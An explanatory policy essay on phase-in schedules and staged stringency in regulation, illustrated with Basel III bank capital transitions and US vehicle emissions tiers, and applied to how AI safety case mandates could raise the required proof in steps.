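# Phase-in schedules and staged stringency in regulation, and how AI safety case mandates could use them

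## What a phase-in is and what it can stage

A phase-in is a schedule under which a rule's full requirements take effect in steps. Regulators use phase-ins for pollution limits, bank capital, company audits and much else, mostly where firms could not comply immediately or would fight a rule that required them to. For example, according to *CA Toilet Efficiency Law Signed*, a trade-press report in Plumbing & Mechanical, a California law required manufacturers to make a growing percentage of their toilet models water-saving from 2010 onward, and all of them by January 2014.

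Stringency is how much a rule demands of those it covers, so a limit of 0.5 milligrams of soot per mile for new cars is more stringent than a limit of 3 milligrams. A deferral postpones the date on which a requirement applies, for some or all of those covered. In April 2017, for example, US regulators delayed by 60 days a rule on which advisers on retirement savings owe a legal duty to their clients (*Definition of the Term Fiduciary*, 2017). An exemption also releases someone from a requirement, but it has no end date. That is the only difference between the two, and whoever sets an end date can usually move it. An exemption for one group is a carve-out. Small listed companies first had a deferral from section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires an outside auditor to give an opinion on a company's financial controls, and in 2010 Congress gave them a carve-out.

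Grandfathering lets things that existed before a rule applied stay under the old, looser terms. In the United States, someone who buys a new lawnmower can run it for as long as it lasts, whatever limits the government later sets for new models (Huber 2011, *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*). Grandfathering can be permanent, as with the lawnmower, or it can end on a certain date or when a certain event occurs.

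A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Nuclear regulators must approve one before granting a licence to build or operate a plant, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which proposes the same tool for the most capable AI systems.

### Five things a schedule can stage

A schedule can stage the level a rule requires, the share of products that must meet it, the firms it covers, the conditions under which a firm gets more time, and the proof a firm must offer. Real schedules often combine several of these, but they are worth separating because each leaves something different in place if the schedule stops halfway.

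The most familiar method is to raise the required level over time. Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, raised minimum requirements year by year. The US Clean Water Act required industrial dischargers to match the best "practicable" control technology by July 1977 and to meet a stricter standard by July 1983. For toxic pollutants, the stricter standard was the best technology available. Huber records that Congress later moved the 1983 deadline to March 1989. If lawmakers abandon such a schedule partway through, everyone stays at the intermediate level.

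When a phase-in raises the share of products that must comply, each product counted toward that share must meet the whole standard at once, while the rest may keep meeting the old one. The soot limit of 0.5 milligrams works this way. Under the rule that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted in 2024, at least 20 percent of a manufacturer's lighter vehicles must meet the new limits in model year 2027, then 40 percent, 60 percent and, in model year 2030, 100 percent. In May 2026, EPA's *Revision of Tier 4 Criteria Pollutant Standards, Part 1* (2026) proposed a two-year deferral. If the required share never reaches 100 percent, some buyers will keep getting the old product indefinitely.

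Staging by firm gives some regulated firms, usually small or long-established ones, later compliance dates. Owners of existing underground fuel tanks in the United States had until December 22, 1998 to upgrade or close them, while new tanks had to meet the stricter terms from the start. The relief firms get seems to depend heavily on how much of the projected cost they can absorb, as Huber concludes from case studies of trucking and pesticides. Firms given a later date may end up never having to comply.

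A schedule can also set terms for extra time. The US Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) lets a contractor that scores at least 80 percent on a security assessment win a contract with some permitted gaps still open. The contractor's conditional status expires if it does not close them and pass a second assessment within 180 days. Other schemes end relief when a particular event occurs, so how long the relief lasts depends largely on who controls that event. Existing coal-fired power plants kept their protection under the Clean Air Act until their owners modified them, so an owner could keep it by avoiding anything that counted as a modification. Existing hazardous waste sites kept looser terms until the EPA decided on their permits. Thousands of applications piled up, so those terms lasted for years without anybody having chosen that.

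The last thing a schedule can stage is the evidence a regulator requires, including who must check it and how thoroughly. The Pentagon's program is an example. Contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information already had to meet 110 security requirements under their contracts, but the department mostly took their word for it. The new program starts with self-assessments and moves on to certification by outside firms, with government assessors for the most sensitive work. For most of these contractors, only the checking changes. A stall in such a schedule can go unnoticed because every substantive requirement is already in force, even though nobody outside the firm has checked compliance.

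### Why regulators stage a rule

The economic argument starts from the fact that equipment lasts. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, considers a factory that installed a smoke scrubber five years ago to meet the rules at the time. A better and cheaper scrubber is now available. A new factory should clearly install it. But the old factory's owner would pay the full price of the new scrubber plus the cost of removing the old one, and the public would gain only the difference in pollution between the two.

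In one of Shavell's illustrations, a $1,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $500,000 accident from 10 to 8 percent. It removes $10,000 of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But if an older device had already brought the chance down to 8.1 percent, the new one would remove only $500 of expected harm, half of what it costs. Society would then do better to let the old device wear out, which a phase-in or a period of grandfathering allows.

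The argument applies only to durable precautions, a limit that matters for any rule about proof. Inspecting a tank for leaks is a recurring effort that costs the same this year whatever the firm did last year, so Shavell sees no reason to let past practice hold back a stricter rule. Trained staff and reporting systems fall in between, since a firm pays for them once and uses them for years.

Phase-ins also give firms time to prepare. The EPA estimates that carmakers need a year to 18 months to adjust production plans. A US privacy rule for financial firms took effect in November 2000 but required compliance only from July 2001, so that firms could set up policies and systems, as the eCFR's *Effective date; transition rule* explains. Regulators also need time to learn. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a government could at first require AI developers to submit safety cases but have no power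 to penalise them or restrict their systems. Officials would gain practice in reviewing safety cases, and would get enforcement powers only if evidence emerged that future systems pose serious risk.

The Department of Defense based its phases on the type of assessment partly because it needed time to train enough assessors. It expected outside firms to complete 135 certification assessments in the first year, 673 in the second, 2,252 in the third and 4,452 in the fourth, and it estimated that about 8,350 medium and large companies would eventually need one. Requiring all of them at once would have produced a queue, or hurried assessments by inexperienced assessors.

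In practice, perhaps the strongest reason for a phase-in is political. *The Institutional Dynamics of Transition Relief* (Masur and Nash, 2010) presents an argument from the law professor Saul Levmore that compares three options: the status quo, the new rule at full strength, and the new rule with some relief for those it hurts. Even if the full-strength rule would be best, the people it hurts may have enough power to block it. Relief is then worth granting as long as the softened rule is better than the status quo. The argument is sound, but it assumes that the softened rule stays roughly as agreed, and a schedule gives opponents several more chances to soften it.

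### What staging costs

Some scholars dispute that governments owe firms a gradual transition to new rules. The economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow argued in 1986 that nobody compensates a company when a new technology or a recession ruins its plans, and that changes in the law should be treated the same way. Firms that expect relief have less reason to anticipate such changes. Later writers, including Masur and Nash, accept relief in limited circumstances but hope it will stay rare.

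The obvious drawback of a phase-in is that harm continues in the meantime. Coal plants are a notorious example. In the 1970s, Congress set strict limits for new plants and largely exempted old ones, probably expecting them to retire soon. Because the controls made new plants expensive, many owners kept the old ones running, in some cases for decades longer than expected. The effect on pollution is less certain. One study that Huber cites found pollution 27 percent higher in states that grandfathered existing sources than in states that did not. Another found that regulation made the stock of plants older but reduced total emissions. Society would probably not have been better off with no rule at all.

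Staging also gives opponents time to fight a rule, and those granted relief have an interest in keeping it. Masur and Nash describe how lobbying that wins relief leads to more lobbying to extend it. Firms that expect an extension have a reason to wait for it rather than comply. Established firms may also gain an advantage over newcomers, which must meet the strict terms from their first day.

The interval before a rule's first step is risky even if nobody tries to exploit it, because the facts behind the rule can change in the meantime. The EPA's 2024 vehicle emission limits rested on a forecast that electric cars, which count as zero emissions in a manufacturer's average, would sell in large numbers. In 2025 Congress ended tax credits for buyers early and voided the federal waiver behind California's own electric car rules. Sales forecasts fell, and the EPA proposed keeping the old limits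 for two more model years, arguing that manufacturers no longer had time to adapt. It also plans another rulemaking on the limits themselves. Carmakers that had planned around electric sales have a real problem with the 2027 date, but a two-year delay would also leave the final standard open to revision during that time.

Fixed dates help against this, but they have problems too. Huber points out that missed or unenforced deadlines make later ones less believable, and that firms facing a rigid deadline will lobby for a lenient one. The deadline for underground tanks was backed by fines of up to $11,000 a day, yet government auditors later estimated that over a quarter of tanks did not comply with the regulations.

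### What a safety case contains

A rule on safety cases is mainly a rule about proof. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives (the claim), arguments (the reasoning for it), evidence (the facts behind the reasoning) and scope (the operating conditions under which it all holds). They sketch a safety case for an AI system of the kind available in 2024.

The claim in the sketch is that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, which Buhl and colleagues define as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument is that the system could not do such harm even if it tried, because it lacks the dangerous capabilities on a list. The evidence includes test results, reports from outside experts who tried to elicit dangerous behaviour, and a record of how specialists chose the list. The operating conditions cover who can use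 the system and how they can access it. Under these conditions, the case also expires once the system has improved beyond a stated margin, through better prompting and tools or through further training, and the developer must then write a new one. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that this sketch would be enough for a real system. For systems with more dangerous capabilities, the argument would have to rest instead on safeguards or on reasons to think that the system will not use those capabilities.

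Under a checklist, a regulator asks whether the developer ran the listed tests. With a safety case, the developer must also explain why passing those tests means the system is safe enough, and the reviewer starts by assuming it is unsafe. Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules made engineers think hard about the whole system. However, rules are public, take less work to check, and can be applied consistently, whereas reviewing a safety case depends on judgement and may happen largely out of public view. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

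Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) warn in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a badly done safety case becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided. They think current proposals for AI run this risk because most of them justify a finished system at release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. In established industries, the safety case therefore begins with development and continues until the system goes out of use.

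Developers must redo much of the testing, writing and review behind a safety case for each system, so on Shavell's reasoning the argument for long relief is weak. The shortage of experienced reviewers is a better reason to go slowly, and it should ease with practice. A law could therefore fix the safety claim from the start and raise the proof required in steps, from a document that the developer writes and files to one that an independent reviewer can reject. The early steps take little effort and are easy to agree on, but a law that stopped there would leave developers vouching for their own systems, so the hard problem is designing the steps so that the last one happens.

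## Basel III: raising bank capital requirements year by year

Basel III raised the capital ratio required of banks in small yearly steps, and every bank it covered had to meet each one. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose members are central banks and regulators from 28 jurisdictions, wrote the agreement after the 2008 financial crisis. The agreement has no legal force until each member turns it into national rules. The Committee kept its dates for the first set of steps, from 2013 to 2019. The later steps, which limit how far banks can rely on their own risk models, have been delayed in several large jurisdictions, and regulators have often justified one delay by pointing to another.

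### What the ratio measures

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if the bank sold everything it owned and paid off its debts. If a bank has made loans worth 100 and owes 93 to depositors and other lenders, its capital is 7, and the loans can lose up to 7 in value before anyone who lent to the bank loses money. The Basel schedule mainly concerns common equity, which absorbs losses first and consists largely of ordinary shares and profits the bank has kept.

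Regulators compare capital with risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky assets count for more than safe ones. A US proposal of March 2026, for example, would count the safest home mortgages at 20 percent of their value and loans to companies with good credit at 65 percent, according to the law firm Jones Day's summary, *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework Part I* (2026). At a 7 percent requirement, a bank would need $14,000 of capital for $1 million of those mortgages and $45,500 for $1 million of those loans.

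Regulators publish a standard method for calculating the weights, but they let some banks use their own models instead. Lower weights reduce the capital a bank must hold, so banks have an incentive to use models that produce low weights. The Committee therefore added an output floor, which prevents a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below a fixed percentage of what the standard method gives.

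### The steps from 2013 to 2019

Before Basel III, banks needed common equity of 2 percent of risk-weighted assets. Basel III raises this to 7 percent, made up of a 4.5 percent minimum and a 2.5 percent "conservation buffer". A bank may draw on the buffer in bad times, but the closer it gets to the minimum, the less it may pay out in dividends and bonuses. The steps below come from *Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision announces higher global minimum capital* (2010), a press release from the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee.

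| From 1 January | Minimum | Buffer | Total | Share of deductions applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3.5% | none | 3.5% | none |
| 2014 | 4.0% | none | 4.0% | 20% |
| 2015 | 4.5% | none | 4.5% | 40% |
| 2016 | 4.5% | 0.625% | 5.125% | 60% |
| 2017 | 4.5% | 1.25% | 5.75% | 80% |
| 2018 | 4.5% | 1.875% | 6.375% | 100% |
| 2019 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 7.0% | 100% |

Banks used to count some items as capital that are worth little in a crisis, such as certain tax reliefs they hope to use against future profits. Basel III made banks subtract these items in steps, as the last column shows, so the definition of capital tightened while the required amount rose.

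Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 100 and common equity of 8, including 2 of items that the schedule gradually requires banks to subtract. Its country lets it count whatever share it does not yet have to subtract. In 2014 the bank subtracts 0.4 and reports 7.6, against a requirement of 4. In 2018 it subtracts the full 2 and reports 6, against a requirement of 6.375. It has lost no money, but it has gone from a wide margin to a shortfall in its buffer. Anyone who compared the bank only with the 2014 rule would have greatly overestimated its capital strength.

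The agreement also grandfathered some older types of capital. Only instruments issued before the announcement on 12 September 2010 qualified, so banks could not rush to issue more of them afterwards. From 2013 banks could count at most 90 percent of the old stock toward their capital, and this cap fell by ten points each year until the relief ended automatically.

### The steps of the output floor

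The Basel Committee agreed on the output floor in 2017 and first planned to start it in 2022. In March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, it delayed the whole schedule by a year. The Committee's *Transitional arrangements* now set the floor at 50 percent in 2023 and raise it to 72.5 percent in 2028.

The table follows a bank whose own models give risk-weighted assets of 100, while the standard method gives 170. The bank must use the higher of its own figure and the floor.

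| From 1 January | Floor | Floor for this bank | Risk-weighted assets it must use | Capital needed at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 85 | 100 | 7.00 |
| 2024 | 55% | 93.5 | 100 | 7.00 |
| 2025 | 60% | 102 | 102 | 7.14 |
| 2026 | 65% | 110.5 | 110.5 | 7.74 |
| 2027 | 70% | 119 | 119 | 8.33 |
| 2028 | 72.5% | 123.25 | 123.25 | 8.63 |

The first two steps don't require this bank to hold more capital. The floor first binds at 60 percent, and by the end the bank needs about 23 percent more capital for the same assets. If a regulator froze the schedule at 60 percent, half the steps would be complete and the floor would be at more than four-fifths of its final level, but the bank would have raised less than a tenth of the extra capital the full schedule requires. Counting completed steps is therefore a poor way to judge how much of a phase-in has happened.

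National supervisors may also cap the increase at 25 percent of the bank's own figure to ease the transition. The cap does not affect the bank above, whose 123.25 is below the limit of 125. But if the standard method gave 200, the floor would be 130 in 2026 and 140 in 2027, and the cap would hold the bank at 125 in both years. When the cap ended, the final step would raise the bank's figure from 125 to 145. The trade publication Risk.net warned of this general kind of jump in *Output floor cliff edge effects threaten EU banks*, which used data from the European Banking Authority. Capping a firm's requirement while the rule keeps tightening makes the last step larger, and therefore easier to lobby against.

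### What a faster transition would have cost

Suppose a bank has capital of 5 and risk-weighted assets of 100, and must reach a capital ratio of 7 percent. It can add 2 of capital, by keeping profits or selling shares, or it can cut its risk-weighted assets to about 71, mostly by lending less. In 2010 many economies were still weak, and regulators feared that banks in a hurry would cut lending. The governors said that the transition would let banks reach the standards "through reasonable earnings retention and capital raising" while they continued to lend.

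The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, set up the Macroeconomic Assessment Group to estimate how much the transition to higher capital requirements could slow the economy. Stephen Cecchetti, then chief economist of the Bank for International Settlements, led the group, which included modelling experts from central banks and regulators in 15 countries and from several international institutions. They estimated how far banks would raise the price of loans or tighten lending, ran those changes through models of the wider economy, and compared the results with a forecast without the new rules. *Assessing the macroeconomic impact of the transition to stronger capital* (2010), the group's interim report, estimated that each extra percentage point of required capital, phased in over four years, would lower GDP by at most about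 0.19 percent compared with that forecast.

If a four-year phase-in costs at most 0.19 percent of GDP for each point of capital, a longer one cannot save more than that small amount. The interim report came out in August 2010, but in September the governors chose a path that ran to 2019. The Macroeconomic Assessment Group's *Final Report* in December studied the eight-year transition they had already adopted. The modelling therefore does little to explain why the schedule had to be so long.

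The estimate averages over many countries and models, and the damage could have been much worse where banks were weakest. The study examined the cost of the transition, and a separate Committee study examined the net benefits of the completed rules. Neither was meant to cover the danger of leaving banks thinly capitalised for several more years.

### Banks that moved before they had to

Large banks built up capital ahead of schedule. In 2010 the governors had said that large banks would need "a significant amount of additional capital". The BIS later published monitoring figures for 31 December 2012, the day before the first step, which measured banks against the final rules and ignored the phase-in. The large banks in its sample were short of the 4.5 percent minimum by only €2.2 billion in total, so very few of them can have been far below it, although it would not apply until 2015. Their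 shortfall against the full 7 percent was €115 billion, six years before that requirement was due to apply.

The usual explanation is that investors compared banks on the final ratio and distrusted those that fell short of it. This is plausible, because an investor buying shares in 2012 would care about a requirement certain to apply in 2019, but it can't be confirmed from the aggregate figures. Supervisory pressure also contributed. Under the 2010 agreement, banks below 7 percent were expected to keep enough of their profits to reach it "as soon as reasonably possible", and national authorities could set shorter transitions. Some banks would probably have rebuilt their capital after heavy losses even without a new rule.

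All of these pressures except the last depended on a published end point. Nobody could have calculated the €115 billion if the Committee had announced only the 3.5 percent step and promised to settle the rest later. The calculation is unusually easy for Basel III because its end point is a number. A law on AI safety cases would have no numerical end point, but it could specify from the start who must eventually review the case and what that reviewer can reject. Customers, insurers and investors could then ask a developer how close it was to meeting the final requirements, years before they took effect.

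### How the last steps slipped

The Fundamental Review of the Trading Book has been the hardest part of the agreement to introduce. Its rules set the capital a bank must hold against falls in the market price of the shares, bonds and derivatives it trades. Banks had far too little capital against such losses in 2008. The Committee adopted the rules in 2016, revised them in 2019, and planned to start them in January 2022, but the pandemic delayed them to January 2023 as well.

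The pandemic delay gave every member the same new date, but members then followed different schedules. Japan's large banks have applied Basel III in full since March 2024, and Switzerland introduced the trading rules in 2025, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2026), the summary of a seminar for regulators and bankers. Canada also went ahead, but the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom did not.

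In the United States, Michael Barr, then head of bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, tried twice to introduce the remaining rules. His first version would have raised capital requirements for the biggest banks by 19 percent and his second by 9 percent, Banking Dive reported. Neither became final. In March 2026, under his successor Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued new proposals. The largest banks would calculate one set of ratios instead of two and could use their own models only for market risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026).

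This version would lower requirements overall. The Basel part alone would raise common equity requirements for the largest banks by about 1.4 percent, Jones Day notes, but the package also cuts an extra charge on the most important banks and comes alongside looser stress tests. Barr, the only one of seven governors to vote against the package, put the combined effect at a 4.8 percent cut. Governor Christopher Waller defended the package, arguing that capital requirements "are not free" and that bank customers and the wider economy bear some of the cost (Waller (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Christopher J. Waller*).

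Under the Basel agreement, the standard method helps set the output floor, a lower limit on the capital that a bank using its own models must hold. For trading, the US proposal would instead make the result of the standard method an upper limit on the capital a bank must hold for market risk.

The proposal had no start date either. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that without one, banks' risk teams would struggle to get the money and staff to prepare. In June, banking and housing groups asked for a start no earlier than 2028 (Wolak, 2026, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*). On December 1, Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve should finalise the rules by the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters).

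The EU applied almost all the rest of Basel III, including the output floor, in January 2025. For the trading rules, its law required the European Commission to monitor what other countries did. If they diverged significantly, the Commission could postpone the rules by up to two years and soften them for up to three. In July 2024 it postponed them from 2025 to 2026, because the United States had not made clear when or how it would act. In June 2025, citing further delays in other major jurisdictions, it postponed them again to January 2027, which used up the two years (Regulation Tomorrow (2025)).

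In June 2026 the European Commission used its other power. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) keeps the January 2027 start, but a bank whose capital requirement would rise under the new rules may multiply that requirement by a factor that brings it back to roughly the old level. The bank recalculates the factor every three months. The relief lasts until the end of 2029, so until then the banks the rules were meant to affect most can hold roughly as much capital as before.

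The regulation also requires less proof from banks. To use its own models, a trading desk normally has to pass a regular test of whether its risk model agrees with the model it uses to price its positions. Until the end of 2029, a desk that fails may keep using its own models, and supervisors will use the test only for monitoring. The Commission says that desks have sometimes failed for reasons other than faulty models. That may well be true, but it is a reason to repair the test rather than suspend its consequences for three years.

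The United Kingdom delayed the start of Basel III by two years, to January 2027, but kept 2030 as the year in which the full output floor applies, so the transition is shorter. For market risk, however, banks may keep their existing models until January 2028 so that the UK can align with the American rules if it wants to. By September 2026 the UK regulator was finding the American changes hard to follow, according to Wilkes (2026), in *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves*.

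### Whether a level playing field justifies delay

Each time, regulators gave broadly the same reason, that banks in one country should not bear costs that their foreign competitors escape. The argument is a serious one when applied to trading, because banks can sell derivatives across borders. A desk in Frankfurt that must hold more capital than one in New York for the same trade has to charge more or earn less. If the business moves, the risk moves to a place with looser rules. The argument is much weaker for lending to households and local firms, and the EU treated it that way when it introduced the non-trading rules in 2025 without waiting for the US.

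The evidence on the size of the disadvantage is thin. At the Eurofi seminar, one industry speaker said that EU banks hold common equity of about 16 percent on average and US banks about 13 percent, and attributed most of the gap to extra European requirements. A regulator said that such comparisons may mislead and that lobbying by large international banks often drives the differences between countries. A policymaker added that European banks have lost ground in investment banking for many reasons. The chair complained that nobody had assessed the effects. A Japanese industry representative reported that capital ratios there had stayed stable under the full rules. None of this measures the disadvantage, yet regulators in the EU have put off or offset the trading rules three times, partly because of such evidence.

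Delay also makes it harder in practice for other countries to start, because a country that goes ahead helps create the market for the tools they need. Under the new rules, a bank needs enough observed market prices to include a risk in its main model, and banks were counting on outside firms to sell them the data. The Commission found that the market for this data had developed little because few countries had introduced the rules. European banks were therefore less ready, which was one of the Commission's reasons for relaxing the price requirement until 2030.

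The main weakness of the argument is that it doesn't settle who should go first. The EU pointed to the United States and the UK, and the UK held back its model rules to see what the United States would do. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), Barr warned that loosening could spread too, because dropping the floor for trading "will encourage other jurisdictions to do the same" and could start a "race to the bottom". If each regulator matches the slowest or loosest of the others, the country least willing to act effectively sets the standard for all of them. The comparison also leaves out a benefit of acting alone, which is that a country's taxpayers are less likely to have to rescue its banks if those banks are better capitalised.

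Foreign delay can arguably justify narrow, temporary relief for business that could really move abroad. The EU's clause partly fit this description, since it limited postponement to two years, and that limit held. The 2026 relief also requires banks that use the factor to keep reporting under both the old and the new rules, and a bank that gives up the factor cannot return to it. But the clause left the Commission a second way to give much the same relief once the first had run out, and the Commission has already said that it will reconsider its next step because other countries' departures from the standard may be permanent. If the American rules start in 2028 or later, or still have the cap instead of the floor, European banks will be able to make the same argument when the relief expires.

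## Vehicle emissions standards: raising the share of cars that must comply

The Basel delays spread because regulators waited for one another. Regulators have less reason to wait on American car standards, because anyone selling new cars in the United States must meet them. Congress and the EPA have still moved the dates many times since 1970, though most of the limits eventually took effect. How well each limit survived these delays depended largely on who could postpone it and what carmakers had to do in the meantime.

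### The deadlines of 1975 and 1976

Before 1970, federal officials could set emission limits for cars only as tight as existing technology allowed, which gave manufacturers little reason to improve it. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest manufacturers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls. The next year Congress set the limits itself in the Clean Air Act. Hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) and carbon monoxide had to fall 90 percent below 1970 levels by model year 1975. Nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, had to fall 90 percent below 1971 levels by model year 1976, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, by MECA, an association of emission-control makers. The EPA's chronology, *Milestones*, lists the limits as 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides.

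No carmaker was selling a car that clean, so Congress let the head of the EPA suspend the limits for one year only, if four conditions were met. The suspension had to be essential to the public interest or public health. The companies had to have made every good-faith effort to comply, and they had to show that the technology would not be available in time. Finally, neither a continuing study by the National Academy of Sciences nor any other information could have indicated that it would be.

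Volvo and four American companies applied in the spring of 1972, and the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, turned them all down. Carmakers and their suppliers had tested about 500 cars. Only one had met both 1975 limits, and none had run the 50,000 miles over which a car had to keep meeting them. The EPA adjusted the companies' test results for cleaner fuel, wear, replacement parts and differences between prototypes and production cars, and projected that the companies could probably comply.

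In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the EPA's refusal to suspend the limits back to the agency. Its opinion, *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), compares two possible mistakes, wrongly refusing a suspension and wrongly granting one. An EPA official had argued that wrongly refusing was safer, because the agency could relax the limits later if carmakers turned out to be unable to comply, but could not take back a suspension they had already relied on.

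The judges thought late relief would do more damage than that. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors on the most promising technology. If GM failed in 1974, the EPA would probably relax the limits to whatever GM could manage. Ford would already have tooled up for cars that cost more and drove worse, so the change would penalize the company that had tried hardest. The court also did not believe that the agency would use its formal power to stop sales, since about one American job in seven depended on cars.

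Against this, the court judged that a one-year delay would do modest environmental harm. It also denied that a suspension would weaken the 1976 deadline. A strict rule with a narrow exception is easier to defend than one with none, and the judges wrote that the one-year limit "only strengthens the impact of the absolute standard." That view is reasonable if the suspension lasts only one year.

Ruckelshaus could then require catalytic converters, which clean exhaust through chemical reactions, on nearly all 1975 cars or only some of them, or he could set limits that cars could meet without converters. He chose to require them on some cars, starting with California, where carmakers sold about a tenth of their new cars. He feared that a nationwide start would bring parts shortages, machining errors and assembly defects. The table compares his interim limits with the other limits, in grams per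 mile, using figures from the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973).

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limits, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits, 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits, 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
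| Limits set in 1970 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 (from 1976) |

The year of relief therefore still cut the two pollutants it covered by about half. Ford and General Motors had proposed starting with California, and Ruckelshaus wrote that he was holding them to that proposal.

### Why the postponed limits survived

During the energy crisis of 1974, Congress extended the relief from 1976 to 1977 and let the EPA grant one further year. The agency granted it in 1975 because it was concerned that converters gave off sulphuric acid. Congress then adjusted the standards in its 1977 amendments (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The hydrocarbon limit would apply from 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit from 1981, with waivers for some models. Congress also raised the nitrogen oxides limit from the original 0.4 grams to 1.0, starting in 1981.

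Carmakers met the hydrocarbon limit five years late and the carbon monoxide limit six years late. The 1990 amendments restored the 0.4-gram limit for nitrogen oxides, which carmakers phased in between 1994 and 1996, roughly two decades after the original deadline.

The first two limits probably survived for several reasons. The statute set them, so the EPA could not weaken them on its own, and each suspension expired on a fixed date unless Congress voted to change it. The interim limits also changed what companies built. In 1975 most new cars had converters, far more than the California share, and filling stations had begun to sell the unleaded petrol that converters need, so carmakers could hardly argue that the technology did not exist.

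The nitrogen oxide limit had the same legal protection but fared much worse. The converters of 1975 did little about nitrogen oxides, so manufacturers built up no comparable experience, and Congress relaxed the limit. Later legislators can change a target written into a statute, so getting firms to build part of the solution during the delay may do as much to make it last as the legal wording.

International Harvester argued that it could not build its 1975 pickups under the limits. The court held that Congress had meant the 1975 limits for passenger cars and told the EPA to regulate light trucks separately, but it set no end date. Separate treatment made sense when most buyers used light trucks to haul loads, but it mattered more as families began buying them in place of cars. By 2000, light trucks and sport utility vehicles produced as much pollution as passenger cars, partly because their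 limits were looser. The EPA's *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2000) finally announced a single set of limits for both.

### How the tiers work

The EPA calls each generation of car emissions standards a tier. EPA (2026) dates Tier 1 to the early 1990s, Tier 2 to the 2000s and Tier 3 to model years 2017 to 2025. Tier 4 is due to start in model year 2027. Tier 2 best shows how the agency combines a fleet-average limit with a rising share of cars that must comply.

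A manufacturer first assigns each model to a certification bin, a set of limits that every car of that model must meet. DieselNet's *USA* lists eight permanent bins and three temporary ones. The permanent bins' limits on nitrogen oxides range from zero in bin 1 to 0.20 grams per mile in bin 8. The temporary bins had looser limits, to help with the dirtiest vehicles, and expired after the 2008 model year. The manufacturer can choose any bin, but the car must stay within that bin's limits for 120,000 miles.

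The rule also sets a fleet average, so that companies cannot put every car in the dirtiest bin. Tier 2 cars had to average 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, weighted by sales. According to the regulatory text reproduced by J. J. Keller, the calculation uses the limit to which the company certified each car, so a car that runs cleaner than its bin requires does not lower the average any further.

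The schedule then sets the share of vehicles that must belong to this fleet. For cars and lighter trucks, the share was 25 percent in model year 2004, 50 percent in 2005, 75 percent in 2006 and 100 percent in 2007. For heavier pickups and sport utility vehicles, it was 50 percent in 2008 and 100 percent in 2009.

Take a company that sold 100,000 cars in 2004. At least 25,000 had to be Tier 2 cars. Suppose that it put half of those in a bin with a limit of 0.04 grams and half in a bin with a limit of 0.10:

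(12,500 × 0.04 + 12,500 × 0.10) ÷ 25,000 = (500 + 1,250) ÷ 25,000 = 0.07

The company met the standard exactly, even though half of its Tier 2 cars were above the average. If it had put the dirtier half in the 0.07 bin, its average would have been 0.055, and it would have earned 375 credits (0.015 grams on each of 25,000 cars). A company could save credits for a later year or sell them to a competitor that had missed the average. It could also carry a shortfall forward and make it up later.

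During the phase-in, the other 75,000 cars had to meet an interim average of 0.30 grams, which kept companies from balancing their clean models with much dirtier ones. The table shows the average that the two requirements allowed across all 100,000 cars.

| Model year | Cars that must meet Tier 2 | Average allowed for Tier 2 cars | Average allowed for the rest | Average across all cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
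| 2004 | 25,000 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.2425 |
| 2005 | 50,000 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.185 |
| 2006 | 75,000 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.1275 |
| 2007 | 100,000 | 0.07 | none left | 0.07 |

Each step cut the permitted average by the same amount, so the number of steps completed was a fair measure of progress, unlike with the Basel output floor. If the EPA had stopped at 75 percent, it would have achieved three-quarters of the reduction. The schedule also gave companies time to redesign a few models each year, which suits an industry that replaces its models in rotation.

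Phasing in a standard by share of cars has two drawbacks. A company naturally starts with the models that are cheapest to clean up, so the last quarter of the fleet is the hardest to bring into compliance, and the company gains most from a delay just before the end. A share requirement may also change nothing if enough of a company's products already comply. The EPA acknowledges that a company could meet the first step of the Tier 4 soot limit, in 2027, without adding a filter to any petrol car if it sold enough electric cars, which produce no exhaust soot.

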